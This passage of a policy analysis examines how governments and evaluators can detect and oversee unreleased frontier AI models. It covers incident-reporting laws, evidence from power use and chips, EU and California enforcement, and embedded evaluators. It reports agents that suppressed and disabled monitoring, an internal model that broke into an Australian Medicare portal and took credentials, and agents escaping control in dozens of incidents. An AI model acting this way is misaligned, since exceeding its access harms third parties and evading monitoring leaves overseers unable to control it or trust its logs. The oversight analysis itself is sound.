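SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require an incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use, so a report could give a state its first official notice of an unreleased model. But a report arrives only after something has gone wrong, and the threshold for reporting is high. Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that even the Hugging Face break-in seemingly did not qualify under the California, New York or Illinois law. Transformer also reports that California has a single AI Science Advisor to review the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, and that the advisor can do little about an alarming summary except alert the attorney general.

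Outsiders sometimes find possible breaches by comparing a company's documents. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report, describes how the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in 2026. OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to give each new model a risk level in four categories. The group could not find those levels in the documents for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders could not run this check on a private model, because the company publishes no such document for it.

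An authority with grounds to issue a subpoena can learn much more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported losing control of its agents in 27 incidents but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it attacked anyone. Still, the difference suggests that even a well-known company may leave many incidents unpublished until an official asks about them.

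The company's own records may also be incomplete. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An investigator relying on an unreleased model's logs would have to check that the model had not interfered with them.

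### Chips, power and satellite images

It is hard to hide a data centre large enough for the run in Cases A to D. In the earlier example, that run occupied 100,000 H100 chips for about 31 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling could roughly double that:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

Over 31 days, the site would use about 104 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Satellite images could show the building, its substation and its cooling equipment, and the electricity supplier would know how much power the site used each hour. Neither source shows what the chips are computing. The site could be training one large model, training twenty small ones, or running a chatbot for millions of customers.

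The pattern of power use might help a little in telling training from serving customers, since a training run tends to draw heavily day and night while customer demand rises and falls. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to distinguish because much of the compute goes to running the model. A large run will also stand out less as countries build more capacity. The 140 megawatts in this example are 1% of the 14 gigawatts that Saudi Arabia plans. A developer willing to take longer could use 20,000 chips instead, drawing about 28 megawatts, and finish in roughly five months.

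A government can learn from export licences how many chips a buyer may receive and where they should go. Multiplying that number by the chips' speed gives a loose upper limit on training compute. In a year, 100,000 H100s could complete almost twelve runs of this size, but they might complete none. The owner may also rent the chips to someone the licence does not name.

| Evidence | Is there a data centre large enough? | Did a company train a particular model there? |
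|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Usually clear | No evidence |
| Power use | Clear, if the supplier shares its data | At most, signs of heavy continuous computing |
| Chip export records | Likely, if the chips reached the site | No evidence |
| Cloud company's records | Clear | The customer, the number of chips and the dates, but probably not the model |
| Developer's logs or an employee's account | Clear | Potentially direct evidence |

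Cloud records are the most direct evidence of a training run, but they exist only if the developer rents its chips. Even then, American cloud companies currently have no general duty to report large runs by foreign customers.

Physical evidence is most useful as a reason to ask questions. If a developer reported no large training runs while its site drew 140 megawatts for a month without serving any customers, a regulator would have good grounds to demand an explanation. To prove that the company had trained a particular model, the regulator would still need the company's records, the model's weights or a witness.

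### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the model as experimental, for internal use only and not intended for release. OpenAI had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model should have used published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on the server that hosted them.

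Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament:

- **18 June (19 June in Australia):** the model entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, during a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.
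- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** staff found the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirmed that its system had the weakness OpenAI described.

By Australian dates, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to tell the government. In those 83 days, the government did not notice that a foreign company's private model had affected one of its servers. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

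The email was also less complete than OpenAI's later account. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement, as summarized by IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Both said the model had not accessed patients' records.

No reporting duty clearly applied. Nothing reported about the Medicare access fits SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. If it had, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovery, by 27 August at the latest, but the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Kwon and Casper read the EU's Code of Practice as requiring companies to report serious incidents even for models they never release. But it is doubtful that the Code covered this model, and reports under it go to the AI Office. Australia's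 data-breach scheme requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach, so it does not bind an intruder.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better. It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This describes the Medicare access well, but a duty to monitor would not oblige anyone to tell the victim. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the federal task force under Jay Clayton may also consider a duty to notify the US government of breaches. Australia could still have to wait for the US government to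 pass the information on. The Australian government may introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) sets out the main articles. How useful these powers are against an offshore developer depends largely on whether the developer has other business in the EU.

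| Power | Developer with other EU sales | Developer with no EU sales |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Useful, though the company may dispute questions about a private model | Probably no provider to ask |
| Evaluate a model, with technical access (Article 92) | Possible if the private model falls under the Act | Depends on the company's cooperation |
| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Market measures work against models on sale, but not against the private one | Nothing to withdraw |
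| Impose fines (Article 101) | The Commission can collect from EU assets | Very hard to collect |

A company that sells any general-purpose model in the EU is already a provider. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask it for any further information necessary to assess its compliance. In Case D, the Commission could ask how the developer made the smaller model and whether that process depended on a larger one, which matters under the Commission's guidelines on internal use. The Commission can therefore use the sale of one model as a reason to ask about another, and so avoid the problem that Kwon and Casper describe.

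The Commission's experts can evaluate a model through a remote connection, without visiting the zone. Market restrictions are much less useful, since nobody can recall a model that has no users outside the company. Article 93 also does not seem to let the Commission withdraw the smaller model in Case D merely to punish the developer for how it handles the larger one. The Commission would need to find a problem with the smaller model itself, or find that the two are versions of one model.

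The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million, wherever it earns the money. A fine for refusing to answer a valid request could be easier to defend in court than one that depended on treating internal use as placing the model on the market.

The Commission's case against the host-state company in Cases A and B would probably fail at the first step, because the company is not a provider. Even if the Commission imposed a fine, it would need to find assets in the Union, since courts elsewhere do not normally collect a foreign government's penalties. Its only real leverage would be the company's hope of selling in Europe one day. The Commission would have more leverage in Case C, where the company has a European office that probably has a bank account, and in Case D,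 where it has European customers and revenue.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of a Commission FAQ. This approach suits companies that want to stay on good terms with EU regulators but is of little use against a developer that the AI Office has not heard of.

### California's penalties

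SB 53's penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation. For a developer at the $500 million revenue floor for large frontier developers, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's 3%. California's maximum does not rise with turnover as the EU's does, although penalties for several violations could add up. But California does not have to show that the developer placed anything on a market, so it can penalise a Californian company for breaking its own safety framework even if the model has stayed on a server in Riyadh.

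Bonta's suit against OpenAI instead rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers a community. Neither claim depends on release, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites the Australian websites.

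The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000, although it might count violations differently. California is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court with authority over a company can generally order it to change what it does abroad, so an injunction could cover tests in an offshore zone. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

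The suit followed a public break-in and many public claims about safety. An attorney general would have very little to plead under either doctrine against a company that has said nothing about a stored model and has had no incident with it.

### Embedded evaluators

Some companies are now voluntarily letting outsiders see their unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with roughly the access its employees have, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the practice, arguing that a test of the finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the dates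 support its argument.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

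Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture is working on model evaluations through its AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already has a joint business group with it, which complicates Accenture's role as an independent reviewer.

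OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo, for example, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

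Outsiders learn more about what a private model does from these arrangements than from any state report. METR can look at an unfinished model, its training records and the company's monitoring, whereas California receives only a summary. But the company chooses the evaluators, and they cannot stop a run.

The published terms cover access to systems, models and particular runs, but do not guarantee access to every site. If Anthropic trained a model in Riyadh using its ordinary internal systems, METR might well come across it. OpenAI's first phase covers specific assessments, so a run in a foreign subsidiary could fall outside them without breaking the agreement. It would help if, for each assessment, the company stated in writing that it had disclosed all its large training runs, wherever they took place. The host-state company has made no pledge.

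### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September, is a one-page commitment to internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that the controls should monitor models during both training and deployment, so a company could not exclude a model just because it was unreleased. Each company should also have an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

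Most of this had yet to be done in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its compliance with the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's work.

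Neither law firm's summary mentions a territorial limit. The promises concern a company's models, so the most natural reading is that they cover models it trains abroad, but nobody outside the company could hold it to that reading. The signatories include SpaceX, the parent of xAI, which is building infrastructure in Saudi Arabia with Humain. Humain has not signed, so the accord would not cover a model it trained for itself on the same site.

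A voluntary promise can still gain some legal force once a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and California's suit alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. If a signatory claimed that auditors checked all its frontier models while it hid one from them in an offshore zone, that claim could become the basis of a case. The authorities would first have to find out about the model, perhaps from an employee.
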